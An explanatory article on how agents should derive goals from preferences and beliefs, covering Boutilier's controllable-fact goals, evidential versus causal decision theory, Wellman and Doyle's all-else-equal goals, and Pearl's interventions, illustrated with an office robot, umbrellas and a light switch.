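# Should agents evaluate goals by counterfactual changes to the facts they control?

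## What does it mean to judge a goal by changing what one controls?

An agent choosing a goal already has beliefs about its surroundings, including some about facts it could change. Logicians, philosophers and AI researchers have asked what the agent should do with these beliefs when it compares goals. One answer is that it should set them aside, hold fixed only what it cannot influence, and look for the best situation it could bring about.

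*Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation* (Boutilier, 1994) illustrates the problem with an office robot. The robot can bring its owner coffee or tea, and it can turn the office thermostat up or down. It knows that the sky is overcast, the thermostat is low, and it has brought neither drink yet. It expects rain, since an overcast sky normally means rain. The owner likes to arrive to tea and a warm office if it's raining, and to coffee and a cooler office if it isn't. Before the owner arrives, the robot has to decide whether its goal should be to turn the thermostat up.

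A robot choosing its goals should take the rain as given, because it can't stop it, but not the thermostat setting, which it can change. It is hard to state a rule that gives this result. Suppose the robot considers every situation consistent with its beliefs, picks the best ones, and adopts whatever they have in common as its goals. This works for the rain, because it excludes plans that only suit a dry day. But it fails for the thermostat. If the robot believes the thermostat is low, it is low in every situation the robot considers, including the best ones, so "low" becomes a goal. "No tea" becomes a goal in the same way if the robot believes there is no tea. If the robot had found the thermostat high, "high" would have become a goal, regardless of the weather or what the owner liked.

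Any agent that considers only situations in which a fact is true will never find a reason to change that fact, because it is true even in the best of them. Boutilier's remedy was to let the robot keep its beliefs about the clouds and the rain, which it cannot influence, and drop the requirement that the thermostat be low and the desk empty. The best remaining situation is a wet day with tea and a warm office, which gives the robot its goal.

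### The basic terms

A *world*, or possible situation, is one complete way the relevant matters could be. The robot's problem involves five yes-or-no matters (overcast, rain, coffee, tea, thermostat high), so there are thirty-two worlds, such as "overcast, raining, tea, no coffee, thermostat high". A *preference ordering* ranks worlds from better to worse without saying by how much. For instance, Boutilier gave the drinks priority over the heating, so on a wet day a cold office with tea ranks above a warm office without it. The robot's *knowledge base* is the set of facts it takes itself to know, such as that the sky is overcast.

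Decision theory, the study of rational choice, divides a problem into acts, states and outcomes. An *act* is something the agent can do, a *state* is a way the world may be that affects how the act turns out, and an *outcome* is what an act and a state produce together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Studying is an act, passing is a state, and together they produce an outcome that combines the effort of studying with the benefit of passing.

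*Probability* here measures how strongly the agent believes something, and *utility* measures how much it values an outcome. The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act. Suppose the student gains 100 units of utility from passing and loses 10 from the effort of studying, and the chance of passing is 0.9 with study and 0.4 without. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80, and not studying has 0.4 × 100 = 40.

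The student in the encyclopedia's example instead reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. He makes a mistake close to the robot's by treating the exam result as already fixed, although his choice helps to produce it.

The phrase "its probability if the agent performs the act" can mean more than one thing, and much of the later dispute depends on which meaning is used. *Conditioning* on a proposition means supposing it true and revising one's probabilities while keeping its correlations with everything else. The probability of a state S conditional on an act A, written P(S | A), is the probability of both together divided by the probability of A. For example, a coin may be biased to land heads either 80 per cent or 20 per cent of the time, with each bias equally likely. Before any toss, the probability that the second toss will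 land heads is 0.5. Conditional on heads at the first toss, it is 0.68, because the first result is evidence about the bias.

An *intervention*, usually written do(A), sets A from outside, which changes A's effects but not its causes. If someone places the coin heads up by hand, that is no evidence about its bias, so the probability of heads on the next toss stays at 0.5.

A *counterfactual* is a statement about what would be true if something were different, such as "if the robot had turned the thermostat up at eight, the office would be warm by nine." According to Robert Stalnaker's influential 1968 analysis, such a statement is true when its second half holds in the nearest world where its first half holds. One way to specify that world is through an intervention, which changes the thermostat and whatever depends on it but leaves the weather as it was.

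Finding the thermostat turned up can give a robot evidence that turning it up would not. Suppose the owner turns it up in the evening whenever rain looks likely the next day. A robot that finds it high in the morning then has some reason to expect rain, but it would gain no such reason by turning the thermostat up itself.

### What to set aside, and how to suppose

Two questions are easy to confuse here. The first is whether the agent should set aside its beliefs about what is now true of the things it controls. The second is how it should then assess each alternative, whether by conditioning on it or by changing the controlled fact and holding other facts fixed.

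The robot sets aside its belief about the thermostat only after drawing conclusions from it. If it finds the thermostat high and knows the owner's evening habit, it should first conclude that rain is likely and only then treat the setting as open. Boutilier insisted on this order because a fact the agent controls can be evidence about facts it doesn't control. The robot doesn't have to believe anything false, since it keeps its belief about the thermostat's current setting and leaves open only what the setting will be when the owner walks in. This seems paradoxical partly because Boutilier's logic has no explicit dates, so the present fact and the future goal appear as a proposition and its negation.

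Evidential and causal decision theory are the two main accounts of how to assess the alternatives. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that it would be the best news to learn one had performed. Its adherents evaluate an act by asking how good the world would probably be, given that the agent performs it. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed what the act cannot affect. Its adherents use probabilities that follow causal influence. In one standard version, these are the probabilities of counterfactuals about what would happen if the agent performed the act.

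Under both theories, the robot sets aside its belief that the thermostat will stay low when it evaluates turning it up. It evaluates each option on the supposition that it takes that option. Suppose a robot that uses EDT knows its own sluggish habits and is 95 per cent sure that it will leave the thermostat low. When it conditions on turning the thermostat up, it considers only how things go in the remaining 5 per cent of its probability, so the 95 per cent doesn't affect the answer. If the robot were certain that it would leave the thermostat alone, the calculation would be undefined, because it would require dividing by zero. An agent that uses EDT therefore cannot treat it as settled that the thermostat will stay low while it considers turning it up.

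The rule that gave "low" as the goal is easily confused with EDT because both use conditioning, but they condition on different things. The rule conditions every alternative on what the robot already believes about the thermostat, which removes all the alternatives but one, whereas EDT conditions on each act in turn. The objection that defeats the rule therefore doesn't apply to EDT, and someone can accept it without choosing between EDT and CDT.

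A robot following EDT need not expect rain after turning the thermostat up. High settings and rain go together because of what the owner does in the evening, but the robot conditions on the more specific fact that it turned the thermostat up itself this morning. If its own interference has no connection with the weather, the probability of rain does not change. In the office, then, conditioning and intervention both favour a warm room on a wet day.

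The two methods give different answers when an act is evidence of a relevant fact that it does not cause. The encyclopedia mentions medical cases in which an underlying condition produces both an illness and an attractive behaviour, so the behaviour is a sign of the illness but does not cause it. Someone who conditions on the behaviour will count the illness against it, while someone who holds the underlying condition fixed will not. Philosophers call decisions with this structure Newcomb-type cases, after a puzzle about a reliable predictor and two boxes of money.

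Boutilier's 1993 paper *A Modal Characterization of Defeasible Deontic Conditionals and Conditional Goals* raises the same issue in a footnote on the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each of two agents does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. If one agent assumes that the other reasons as it does, its own cooperation is a sign that the other cooperates. Boutilier wrote that to represent this in his logic, the agent must apply the assumption after making its choice and must not carry over its earlier beliefs about the other's conduct, even though that conduct is apparently beyond its influence. So the remedy that works for the thermostat, setting aside the agent's beliefs about what it controls, does not settle whether the agent should hold everything else fixed.

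### Where the question came from

The question about beliefs came out of work on automated planning in the early 1990s. A planning program usually received a description of the current state and a goal, and searched for a sequence of actions leading from one to the other. It did not have to judge the goal. Wellman and Doyle (1991) argued in *Preferential Semantics for Goals* that such goals are an insufficient basis for choosing actions, and proposed to ground them in the preferences that decision theory studies. Boutilier (1993) made the same criticism. A program that has only a goal has no basis for choosing what to do when it cannot reach that goal. Coming close is not always the next best thing, since missing a deadline by a little may be worse than never starting the task. Goals also depend on circumstances. A robot should have its umbrella with it if it rains and leave it at home if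 it does not.

Boutilier expressed this using deontic logic, the logic of obligation, by treating an agent's goals as its duties. Deontic logicians already had a method for less than ideal situations. In one of their standard puzzles, Arabella ought to buy a train ticket to visit her grandmother. If she buys it, she ought to call ahead, but if she does not, she ought not to call. She does not buy it. To find out what she ought to do now, logicians look at the best situations in which she has no ticket, and in those she does not call. The slogan for this was "make the best of a bad situation". That is sensible if the ticket office has closed, but too lenient if Arabella can still buy the ticket, because she still ought to buy it. The robot with its low thermostat is in the same position.

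*From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory* (Pearl, 1993) addressed a related problem in the same year. It gave a decision-theoretic account of statements such as "You ought to do A, if C", as a basis for planning under uncertainty. Boutilier described his system in 1994, at length in the technical report with the office robot and more briefly in *Toward a Logic for Qualitative Decision Theory*. "Qualitative" in these titles means that the agent ranks situations by how good and how normal they are, without needing exact numbers for either.

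The question of how to suppose an act is older and comes from philosophy. According to the *Preface to this edition* (2016) of Ellery Eells's *Rational Decision and Causality*, most philosophers of the late 1960s knew Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which weights each payoff by the agent's degree of belief in getting it, conditional on performing the act. Nozick's *Newcomb’s Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969) introduced the predictor and the boxes to the literature as a case in which this calculation conflicts with another respected principle, that one should take an act that turns out better whatever the state of the world. In 1972 Stalnaker suggested, in a letter to David Lewis, that one could avoid the conflict by weighting outcomes with the probabilities of counterfactuals instead of conditional probabilities. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in 1978 and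 distinguished causal from evidential decision theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they separated an act's value as news from its effectiveness in achieving the agent's goals.

The two lines of work had little contact at first. Boutilier's 1993 bibliography includes Lewis's book on counterfactuals but neither Nozick's paper nor Gibbard and Harper's. Philosophers seldom had to ask whether an agent should set aside its beliefs about what it controls, because they used decision tables, which have a row for every act, including acts the agent fully expects not to perform. A planning program starts with a single list of facts that includes both the low thermostat setting and the overcast sky, and somebody has to specify which of them the program may vary. In work from 1980, Brian Skyrms gave a version of causal decision theory that does make this distinction explicit.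 He separated the factors an act may influence from those it may not, and calculated expected utility under each possible arrangement of the latter.

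## How can goals be derived from what an agent controls?

Boutilier's logic ranks possible worlds in two ways, both of which allow ties. The preference ordering ranks them from better to worse, and the *normality ordering* ranks them from more to less expected. To derive its goals, the robot works out what is normally true given what it knows, sets aside the parts it could change, and finds the best worlds that fit the rest.

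### Preferences that depend on circumstances

Preferences enter the logic through a conditional, I(B|A), which reads "if A, then ideally B". It is true when B holds in all the best worlds where A holds. To check it, one collects the worlds where A is true, keeps the most preferred of them, and sees whether B is true in every one. If A is impossible, the conditional counts as true. (Where there are infinitely many worlds, there may be no best ones, only better and better. The official definition therefore asks for some A-world where B is true, such that B also holds in every A-world at least as good.)

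Only the best A-worlds matter, so further information can reverse a preference. The owner may want an umbrella if it rains, I(U|R), but want no umbrella if it rains and the owner drives to work, I(¬U|R∧D), where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The two statements are consistent, but together they imply that the owner prefers walking in the rain to driving, which the owner may not have intended. If the owner drove in one of the best rainy worlds, that world would also be among the best worlds with both rain and driving, so it would contain no umbrella, which contradicts the first statement.

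Boutilier thought that someone who would much rather drive might still say "I want my umbrella if it's raining" because they assume they won't be able to drive. He called this an expected preference. It concerns the best worlds given rain and whatever normally goes with rain, so a robot that interprets it as an ideal preference will draw the wrong conclusion about driving.

No owner will rank thirty-two worlds by hand, so the robot has to fill in the preferences the owner leaves unstated. For example, an owner who says that blemished parts should ideally be painted might still want an exception for parts bound for a particular warehouse. Boutilier filled such gaps with System Z, Judea Pearl's method for reasoning with defaults. It ranks each world as high as the stated preferences allow, so the warehouse makes no difference unless the owner mentions it.

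System Z has a flaw that would matter in the office. If the owner states only that tea and a warm room are each ideal on a wet day, System Z ranks warm and cold rooms equally once there is no tea. For the robot to prefer a warm room even without tea, the owner has to say more, or the robot needs a refinement of System Z that counts how many preferences a world violates.

### Expectations and ideal goals

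A second conditional, A ⇒ B, has the same form but uses the normality ordering. It is true when B holds in all the most normal A-worlds, and it works as a default rule, such as "if it is overcast, it will rain". The default closure Cl(KB) is the set of propositions α for which KB ⇒ α, that is, everything that is normally true given the knowledge base KB.

The need for it shows up in an example about an umbrella. An agent ranks its situations from best to worst as follows, and the clouds make no difference in themselves:

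1. It stays dry and the agent has no umbrella.
2. It rains and the agent has its umbrella.
3. It stays dry and the agent has its umbrella.
4. It rains and the agent has no umbrella.

The agent knows only that it is cloudy, and cloud normally brings rain. If it picked the best worlds consistent with what it knows, it would pick cloudy, dry ones and leave the umbrella at home. Using Cl(KB), it considers only worlds that are both cloudy and wet, and in the best of those it carries the umbrella. If it then learned that the day would stay dry, its goal would change to leaving the umbrella at home.

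Boutilier's first definition of a goal follows from this. A proposition α is an *ideal goal* if I(α|Cl(KB)) is true, that is, if α holds in all the best worlds that fit everything the agent knows and expects.

This definition fails because I(α|α) is a theorem of the logic. Under any ranking, α is true in the best worlds where α is true, so anything the agent believes is an ideal goal. In the office example, what the robot knows and expects fixes the truth of all five propositions in the problem, which leaves a single world. That world is the best one available only because it is the only one. It is a wet day with a cold office and no tea, and no world is worse by the owner's preferences.

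Keeping only the ideal goals that the robot can control doesn't help. This removes the rain from the list, but the low thermostat and the missing tea stay because the robot controls both.

The definition can also produce bad goals other than facts the agent already believes. Suppose it is raining and someone has not arranged a lift to work. In the best worlds with rain and no lift, they carry an umbrella, so carrying one is an ideal goal. But they don't need an umbrella if they can still arrange a lift and would rather have one.

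The theorem is harmless. Boutilier explains in a footnote to his 1993 paper that it means only that α must be true in the best situations where α is true, not that α ought to be true if it is true. He described ideal goals as the wishes of an agent that cannot change its situation. They are a poor guide to action for an agent that can change its situation.

### Goals within the agent's control

The remedy starts by dividing basic true-or-false statements, called *atoms*, into those whose truth the agent controls and those whose truth it doesn't. The robot controls coffee, tea and the thermostat. For each controllable atom A, the robot has one act that makes A true and another that makes A false, and neither affects any other atom.

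Most propositions combine several atoms, so Boutilier needed definitions that cover combinations too:

- A proposition is *controllable* if, for every way the uncontrollable atoms could be, the agent has some choice that makes it true and some choice that makes it false.
- It is *influenceable* if this holds for at least one way the uncontrollable atoms could be.
- It is *uninfluenceable* if it holds for none.

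"There is tea" is controllable, and "it will rain" is uninfluenceable. "It will rain or the thermostat is high" is influenceable but not controllable, because the robot can make it true or false by changing the thermostat on a dry day, but it is true on a wet day whatever the robot does.

An agent can control a proposition in this sense without knowing how to make it true. "The thermostat is high exactly when it rains" is controllable because, whether or not it rains, one setting makes it true and the other makes it false. But a robot that doesn't know whether it will rain can't tell which setting will make the proposition true.

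The *uninfluenceable belief set*, UI(KB), consists of the propositions in Cl(KB) that the agent cannot influence. The final definition replaces Cl(KB) with UI(KB). A proposition α is a *complete-knowledge goal*, or CK-goal, if I(α|UI(KB)) is true and α is controllable. The name reflects an assumption that UI(KB) settles whether each uncontrollable atom is true or false.

In the office example, the owner's preferences about drinks and heating give the following ranking.

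| Level | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | tea, thermostat high | coffee, thermostat low |
| 2 | tea, thermostat low | coffee, thermostat high |
| 3 | no tea, thermostat high | no coffee, thermostat low |
| 4 (worst) | no tea, thermostat low | no coffee, thermostat high |

The second drink makes no difference to the owner, so on a wet day with tea, it doesn't matter whether there is coffee as well. The heating matters only between worlds that are equally good for drinks, so the ranking is *lexicographic*, like the order of words in a dictionary. Geffner (2013) used preferences of this kind, together with rules that stand for high probabilities, in a model meant both to describe everyday human decisions and to let computer programs make them.

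The robot's knowledge base contains four facts: it is overcast, the thermostat is low, there is no coffee, and there is no tea. The default rule adds rain. The robot then drops the three facts it controls, which leaves "overcast" and "rain" in UI(KB). Eight worlds fit these two facts, one for each combination of coffee, tea and thermostat setting. The two best worlds have tea and a high thermostat, and differ only in whether there is coffee. So tea and a high thermostat are CK-goals, but neither coffee nor its absence is one. The robot moves from the bottom level to the top by achieving these two goals.

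If the owner also preferred clear skies, the robot's goals would be the same. The robot believes the sky is overcast and cannot change that, so it compares only worlds with overcast skies.

Strictly, the robot has infinitely many CK-goals, because anything that follows from a goal, such as "tea or coffee", is also a goal. In practice, it needs a short list of acts that achieves them all, such as "bring tea, turn the thermostat up". Adding coffee to the list would work equally well. Boutilier suggested choosing the shortest list or assigning penalties to acts. An owner who doesn't want two drinks can also add a preference for exactly one.

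### Using evidence before setting it aside

The 1993 version of the example shows what would happen if the robot dropped its belief about the thermostat before drawing conclusions from it. The robot controls the thermostat but cannot influence what the owner wants. The owner normally wants the thermostat low. If it is high, the owner probably set it that way and wants it high. But if the owner stayed home that morning, the caretaker probably turned it up, and the owner still wants it low.

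Suppose the robot finds the thermostat high and knows that the owner is at home. It concludes that the owner wants the thermostat low, drops its belief about the present setting, and adopts "low" as its goal. If it instead doesn't know where the owner is, it concludes that the owner wants the thermostat high, and its goal is to leave the setting alone. The goals are opposite even though the thermostat reading and the preferences are the same in both cases.

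A robot that ignored the reading from the start would get the second case wrong. It would follow the general rule that the owner wants the thermostat low and turn down the heating the owner had just turned up.

In footnotes to both versions, Boutilier wrote that rules such as "if the thermostat is high, the owner wants it high" are evidential rather than causal. The setting is evidence of the owner's wishes but doesn't cause them. A robot that took the rule to be causal could turn the thermostat up and conclude that the owner now wanted a warm office. In this logic, every rule that leads from a controllable fact to another fact has to be evidential, because each act changes only one atom. Acts with side effects therefore need a richer causal model.

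The robot also completes UI(KB) before it considers what to do, so its own choice never counts as evidence about the weather or the owner. This causes no problems in the office, but it rules out the kind of reasoning disputed in Newcomb's problem.

### When the agent does not know enough

The definition of a CK-goal assumes complete knowledge, and CK-goals are questionable guides to action when that assumption fails. Suppose the agent with the umbrella knows nothing about the weather and has no default that favours rain or a dry day. The best world it considers possible is a dry day without the umbrella, so leaving the umbrella behind is a CK-goal. If it then rains, the agent ends up in the situation it ranks lowest.

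Boutilier distinguished two strategies for such cases. Both compare the possible outcomes of *complete actions*, each of which settles every controllable atom. If the agent takes the umbrella, it ends up in its second-best situation if it rains and its third-best if it doesn't. If the agent leaves the umbrella, it ends up in its worst situation if it rains and its best if it doesn't.

An *optimistic* agent chooses an action whose best possible outcome is at least as good as any other action's, so it leaves the umbrella at home. A *cautious* agent chooses an action whose worst possible outcome is at least as good as any other action's, so it takes the umbrella. Decision theorists call these rules maximax and maximin. If several actions tie, only what they all have in common counts as an optimistic or cautious goal.

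He restricted himself to these two rules because they need only a ranking. Minimax regret also requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another, because the agent minimises the largest amount by which it could fall short of what it might have had. Expected utility requires that information and probabilities.

This has an awkward effect on how the agent treats unlikely events. If rain is unlikely enough for "it will stay dry" to be a default, the agent ignores the possibility of rain. If rain is just likely enough that the default no longer holds, a cautious agent bases its decision entirely on that possibility. The agent never gives the possibility of rain an intermediate weight.

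The better strategy depends on what determines the unknown facts. Optimism makes sense when a partner will set them to help the agent as much as possible, and caution when an opponent will set them to do the most harm. Neither reason applies to the weather, which no one controls. Boutilier suggested that when several actions have equally good worst outcomes, a cautious agent should prefer one that turns out better if the worst does not happen.

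Caution also takes more computation. An optimistic agent can choose values for its controllable atoms one at a time, checking at each step that some best world is still reachable. A cautious agent may have to compare every complete action, and twenty controllable atoms allow more than a million.

Sometimes the missing knowledge doesn't affect which action is best. If the robot knows that it will rain but not whether the sky is overcast now, tea and a high thermostat give the best result either way. Boutilier proved that whenever some action guarantees the best outcome that the fixed facts allow, every action a cautious agent could choose guarantees it too.

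An agent that can find out more before acting may not have to gamble. Suppose that it can look at the sky and that it never rains without clouds. A cautious agent would take its umbrella if it couldn't look, but if it sees a clear sky, it can leave the umbrella at home. If it sees clouds, it still takes the umbrella. Boutilier said that an observation has *value* if at least one of its possible results would rule out an action that the agent might otherwise have chosen. No observation is guaranteed to change the agent's choice, because at least one result will always allow the original choice.

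A cautious agent already acts as if the worst will happen, so only good news changes its mind, whereas an optimistic agent changes its mind only in response to bad news. For example, an optimistic agent leaves its umbrella at home unless it hears from the weather office that it is going to rain.

Two observations can be valuable together even when neither is valuable alone. Suppose it might rain in the morning, in the evening, or both. A cautious agent would leave its umbrella at home if it had forecasts of a dry morning and a dry evening, but not if it had only one of them, since it could still get wet at the other time. An agent that assessed its possible observations one by one would conclude that neither forecast was worth getting.

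### Goals that are better with all else equal

Wellman and Doyle had defined goals by a different comparison. They called a proposition a goal if every outcome where it is true is at least as good as the outcome where it is false and everything else is the same. They called it a *strict* goal if the outcome where it is true is also better in at least one case.

This definition works even if the thermostat is already low, because we test whether "low" is a goal by comparing each world where the thermostat is low with the matching world where it is high, whatever the present setting. In the office table, a high thermostat on wet days improves the outcome from level 2 to level 1 with tea, and from level 4 to level 3 without tea. So "high" is a goal given rain, but not in general, because the preference is reversed on dry days.

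On a wet day, then, the two accounts agree about the thermostat, but a goal guarantees something different under each. By Wellman and Doyle's definition, turning the thermostat up improves matters even if the tea never arrives. A CK-goal is only one part of the best combination, and might be useless or harmful without the rest. Suppose the owner most wants the window open and the heating off, next prefers the window shut and the heating on, and hates a shut window with the heating off. "Heating off" is then a CK-goal for a robot that controls both. If the window turns out to be stuck shut, achieving that goal alone makes the owner worse off.

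Boutilier accepted that Wellman and Doyle's goals, which he called absolute, have this advantage, but he objected that very few goals meet the standard. Even the rule against killing has exceptions, such as self-defence, and a designer who wanted to state it as an absolute goal would have to list them all. When the agent with the umbrella does not know the weather, neither taking the umbrella nor leaving it is an absolute goal, so the agent gets no advice, whereas a cautious agent at least knows what to do. Boutilier wrote in the technical report that, in his own account, achieving a goal makes things better with all else *normal* rather than all else equal.

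Whether something is a goal on Wellman and Doyle's account can also depend on how one describes the outcomes, because the description determines what "all else equal" holds fixed. In their example, a person prefers to wear a raincoat when out in the rain and prefers not to otherwise. If one describes outcomes by whether the person wears a raincoat and whether they are out in the rain, neither wearing nor not wearing the raincoat is a goal. But one could replace "out in the rain" with two other features, "wearing a raincoat while not out in the rain" and "wearing no raincoat while not out in the rain", and still distinguish the same outcomes. When the person is not out in the rain, putting on the raincoat changes both of these features, so no two such outcomes differ in the raincoat alone. The only comparisons left are between outcomes where the person is out in the rain, so wearing a raincoat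 becomes a goal.

Wellman and Doyle's definition also makes no reference to ability, so fine weather could be a goal for the robot. They pointed out that achieving even a reachable goal need not raise expected utility, because the definition holds everything else fixed, while the act that achieves the goal may change other things. In one of their examples, a hungry monkey that wants bananas may slip on a peel along the way. Wellman later extended the account to compare any two propositions, not just a proposition with its negation. Boutilier's approach starts from what the agent can change and holds only the rest fixed. This makes it more useful than Wellman and Doyle's for deciding what to do, but it no longer guarantees that each goal is worth achieving by itself.

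### Acting on defaults as if they were certain

The most serious limitation of CK-goals is that the agent forms its expectations before it consults its preferences, and then acts as if those expectations were certain. Boutilier illustrated this with a person who wants to cross a freeway. Running across would save five minutes over walking to the crosswalk, and people who run across normally get to the other side. A person who relies on that default will run, because they compare only worlds in which no car hits them.

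People often reason from uncertain beliefs, usually with good results. *Foundations of Everyday Practical Reasoning* gives the example of a shopper who knows that it is Saturday and expects the grocery store to be closed on Sunday, so goes right away. The shopper doesn't calculate the chance that the store has closed early. But a wrong belief could do serious harm to the person on the freeway, and little to the shopper.

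Boutilier worked out how much an agent can lose by reasoning this way. He supposed that the levels of the preference ordering stand for actual utilities, which the agent does not know. Let ε be the highest probability that at least one of the agent's default beliefs is false. Let Δ be the difference in utility between the best and worst levels, and δ the smallest difference between neighbouring levels. Let u be the utility of achieving the CK-goals when the default beliefs are true.

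The agent's beliefs are true with probability at least 1 − ε, and in that case pursuing its CK-goals gives it utility u, which no other action can exceed. When the beliefs are false, the agent might get the worst possible utility while another action might give the best, a difference of Δ. The agent therefore loses at most εΔ in expected utility compared with the best possible action.

A second result shows that pursuing the CK-goals is at least as good as any action that fails to achieve them whenever (1 − ε)δ is at least as large as εΔ. When the default beliefs are true, such an action leaves the agent at least one level lower, a loss of at least δ. When they are false, the agent might gain up to Δ from it.

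Suppose the four levels in the office are worth 30, 20, 10 and 0, and the chance of rain is 0.9. Then δ is 10, Δ is 30 and ε is 0.1, so the robot can lose at most 3. The condition holds easily, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the robot brings tea and turns the thermostat up, it gets 30 on a wet day and 0 on a dry one, for an expected utility of 27. Bringing coffee as well raises the dry-day value to 20 and the expected utility to 29. Both plans achieve all the CK-goals, so the logic ranks them equally. A robot that prefers the shorter list will therefore leave out the coffee and lose 2 in expected utility, because it ignores the chance of a dry day.

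The condition fails on the freeway. Suppose saving the five minutes is worth 1, being hit by a car is worth −10,000, and a person running across has a one in a thousand chance of being hit. Running then has an expected utility of about −9, compared with 0 for using the crosswalk. The chance of an accident would have to be below about one in ten thousand for the bound to guarantee that running was the better choice.

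The bounds are weaker than they may look, because ε has to cover the chance that any of the default beliefs is false. If an agent relies on ten independent beliefs and each is 99 per cent certain, there is nearly a 10 per cent chance that at least one is false. The derivation also assumes that the probability of the default beliefs is the same whatever the agent does, so it does not apply when an act is evidence about them.

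An agent that knows only separate rankings of likelihood and value cannot check the condition, since it doesn't know ε, δ or Δ. It needs a common measure for the two. Pearl's 1993 system supplied one by assigning probabilities and utilities rough orders of magnitude. Boutilier observed that this leads to stronger conclusions but puts a greater burden on the person who provides the information. He suggested that a robot might instead learn how to trade likelihood against value from instructions. If its owner tells it to run across the street to save three minutes when fetching coffee, it can infer that running is also worth the risk when a courier deadline is at stake.

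### Goals that depend on plans

An agent has to know what it controls before it can work out its CK-goals. Boutilier's technical report describes this as something of a paradox. An agent makes plans to reach its goals, but its goals depend on what it can control, and it may find out whether it can control something only by trying to plan for it. Such a plan might also disturb other facts that the agent had taken as given. The agent could in principle work out a plan for every proposition in every circumstance before choosing any goals, but then it could store the plans and look up the right one, and would not need to derive goals.

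He avoided this problem by treating ability as a rough judgement that the agent makes before it plans. Calling tea controllable means assuming that the robot will find a way to bring tea and that doing so won't interfere with the other things it controls. The robot derives its goals on this assumption and passes them to a planner, a program that works out the detailed steps. If the planner fails, it reports which combination is impossible, and the robot derives its goals again with that combination ruled out.

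Suppose the robot has time to make tea or reach the thermostat before the owner arrives, but not both. It first adopts both goals because it controls each separately. The planner finds no way to achieve them together, and the robot then consults its ranking again, excluding the top-level worlds. The best remaining world for a wet day has tea in a cold office, so the robot makes the tea.

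## Which facts should an agent treat as open to change?

In Boutilier's logic, an act changes the atom it targets and nothing else. Turning the thermostat up makes "the thermostat is high" true but does not make the office warmer. The office example does not need such effects because a high setting stands for a warm room. Boutilier called this model of action naive and wanted to extend it to acts with preconditions and uncertain effects.

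The simplification causes trouble when the owner cares about the temperature instead of the setting. Suppose we add a sixth atom, "the office is warm", and the robot believes that the office is cold. The robot can't change the temperature directly. If we therefore list the atom among those it doesn't control, the robot holds the cold fixed along with the clouds and the rain, so it compares only cold offices and finds no reason to touch the thermostat. If we list the atom as controllable instead, the robot treats the temperature and the setting as separate choices. An owner who wants a warm room and a low heating bill would then give it the goal of a warm room with the thermostat low, which it can't achieve.

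### Seeing and doing

To avoid both mistakes, the robot has to know which facts depend on which. Pearl built his 1993 account of "ought" on this causal knowledge. He started from the difference between finding that something is true, which calls for conditioning, and making it true, which is an intervention. If a farmer finds the ground wet during a drought, he can conclude that it has probably rained and that the reservoir will be fuller too, unless he has just watered the ground himself.

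Pearl used a *causal network* to work out what an intervention changes. This is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. In a network for the office, arrows run from clouds to rain, from the evening forecast to the thermostat setting (because of the owner's habit), and from the setting to the temperature. Normally each variable depends on the variables with arrows pointing to it. An act adds an arrow from the agent's intervention to the variable it changes, and this overrides the other arrows pointing to that variable. If the robot turns the thermostat up, the setting is high whatever the forecast was.

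An act can therefore affect only the variable it sets and that variable's *descendants*, the variables reached by following the arrows forward. The temperature is a descendant of the setting, so the robot should set aside its belief that the office is cold, but it should keep its belief about the rain, which is not a descendant. Pearl thought that such a network also filled a gap in Stalnaker's analysis of counterfactuals. The analysis defines a nearest world without requiring nearness to respect cause and effect, whereas the arrows specify what would change and what would stay the same.

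Pearl read "You ought to do A, given C" as a claim about an agent that has observed C. It means that the agent can expect a much better result from doing A than from not doing it. He measured the agent's beliefs in degrees of surprise. A situation with surprise 0 is a serious possibility, and each further degree makes a situation less likely by an order of magnitude. (Formally, a situation with surprise k has a probability of roughly εᵏ, where ε is a very small number.)

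Combining an observation with an act takes care, because the act may reverse what the agent observed. In one of Pearl's examples, a robot complains that the room is too dark, and a second robot tells it to push the light switch up. The first robot answers that the switch is already up, so the second tells it to push the switch down. A normal switch turns the light on when it is up, and an abnormal one when it is down. Both robots expect the switch to be normal, so an abnormal switch has surprise 1.

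| Situation | Surprise at the start | After seeing that it is dark | After then pushing the switch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| switch up, normal, light on | 0 | impossible | 0 |
| switch down, normal, dark | 0 | 0 | impossible |
| switch up, abnormal, dark | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| switch down, abnormal, light on | 1 | impossible | impossible |

Once the robot has seen that the room is dark, no situation with the light on fits what it knows. If it looked for its best option only among situations that fit, it would conclude that nothing could turn the light on. This is the mistake that made "low" a goal for the thermostat. Pearl avoided it by bringing back the situations the observation had excluded, then removing those in which the switch isn't up. He also added surprise for any change the act doesn't explain. Pushing a normal switch up explains why a dark room becomes a lit one, so the lit room has surprise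 0 and the advice to push the switch up is correct.

When the robot also considers that the switch is already up, only an abnormal switch fits the facts. Pushing the switch down will turn on the light unless the switch has meanwhile become normal. Nothing would explain such a change, so it has surprise 1, and the robot should push the switch down. Although normal switches are more common, the robot keeps what it has learned about the type of switch, because the type is not a descendant of the switch's position.

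Boutilier had asked for the same order of reasoning when he said the robot should draw conclusions from the thermostat before treating its setting as open to change. Pearl extended this order to everything that depends on the act. He also let the other facts change by themselves, but counted it as surprising if they did so for no reason. In his account, holding the rain fixed means assuming that the act doesn't affect it, though the rain may still stop by itself.

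Pearl's account, unlike Boutilier's, doesn't list what the agent can do. One can calculate the effects of do(A) for any variable in the network, including the rain. By Pearl's rule, someone out on a cloudy day without an umbrella ought to stop the rain. He called this "certainly useless advice" and suggested adding burdensome preconditions to the network, so that an act has no effect until the agent has met them. The agent therefore needs to know which variables it can set and which others depend on them.

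### Acts that may not succeed

An intervention sets its variable with certainty, but an agent that decides to do something may fail to do it. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, asked what such an agent is choosing between. One of his examples is a robot whose decision program sends commands to its motors. One command normally moves the robot to the left, but it won't work properly if the floor is slippery or a glass wall is in the way. The robot assigns a probability of 0.2 to such a failure.

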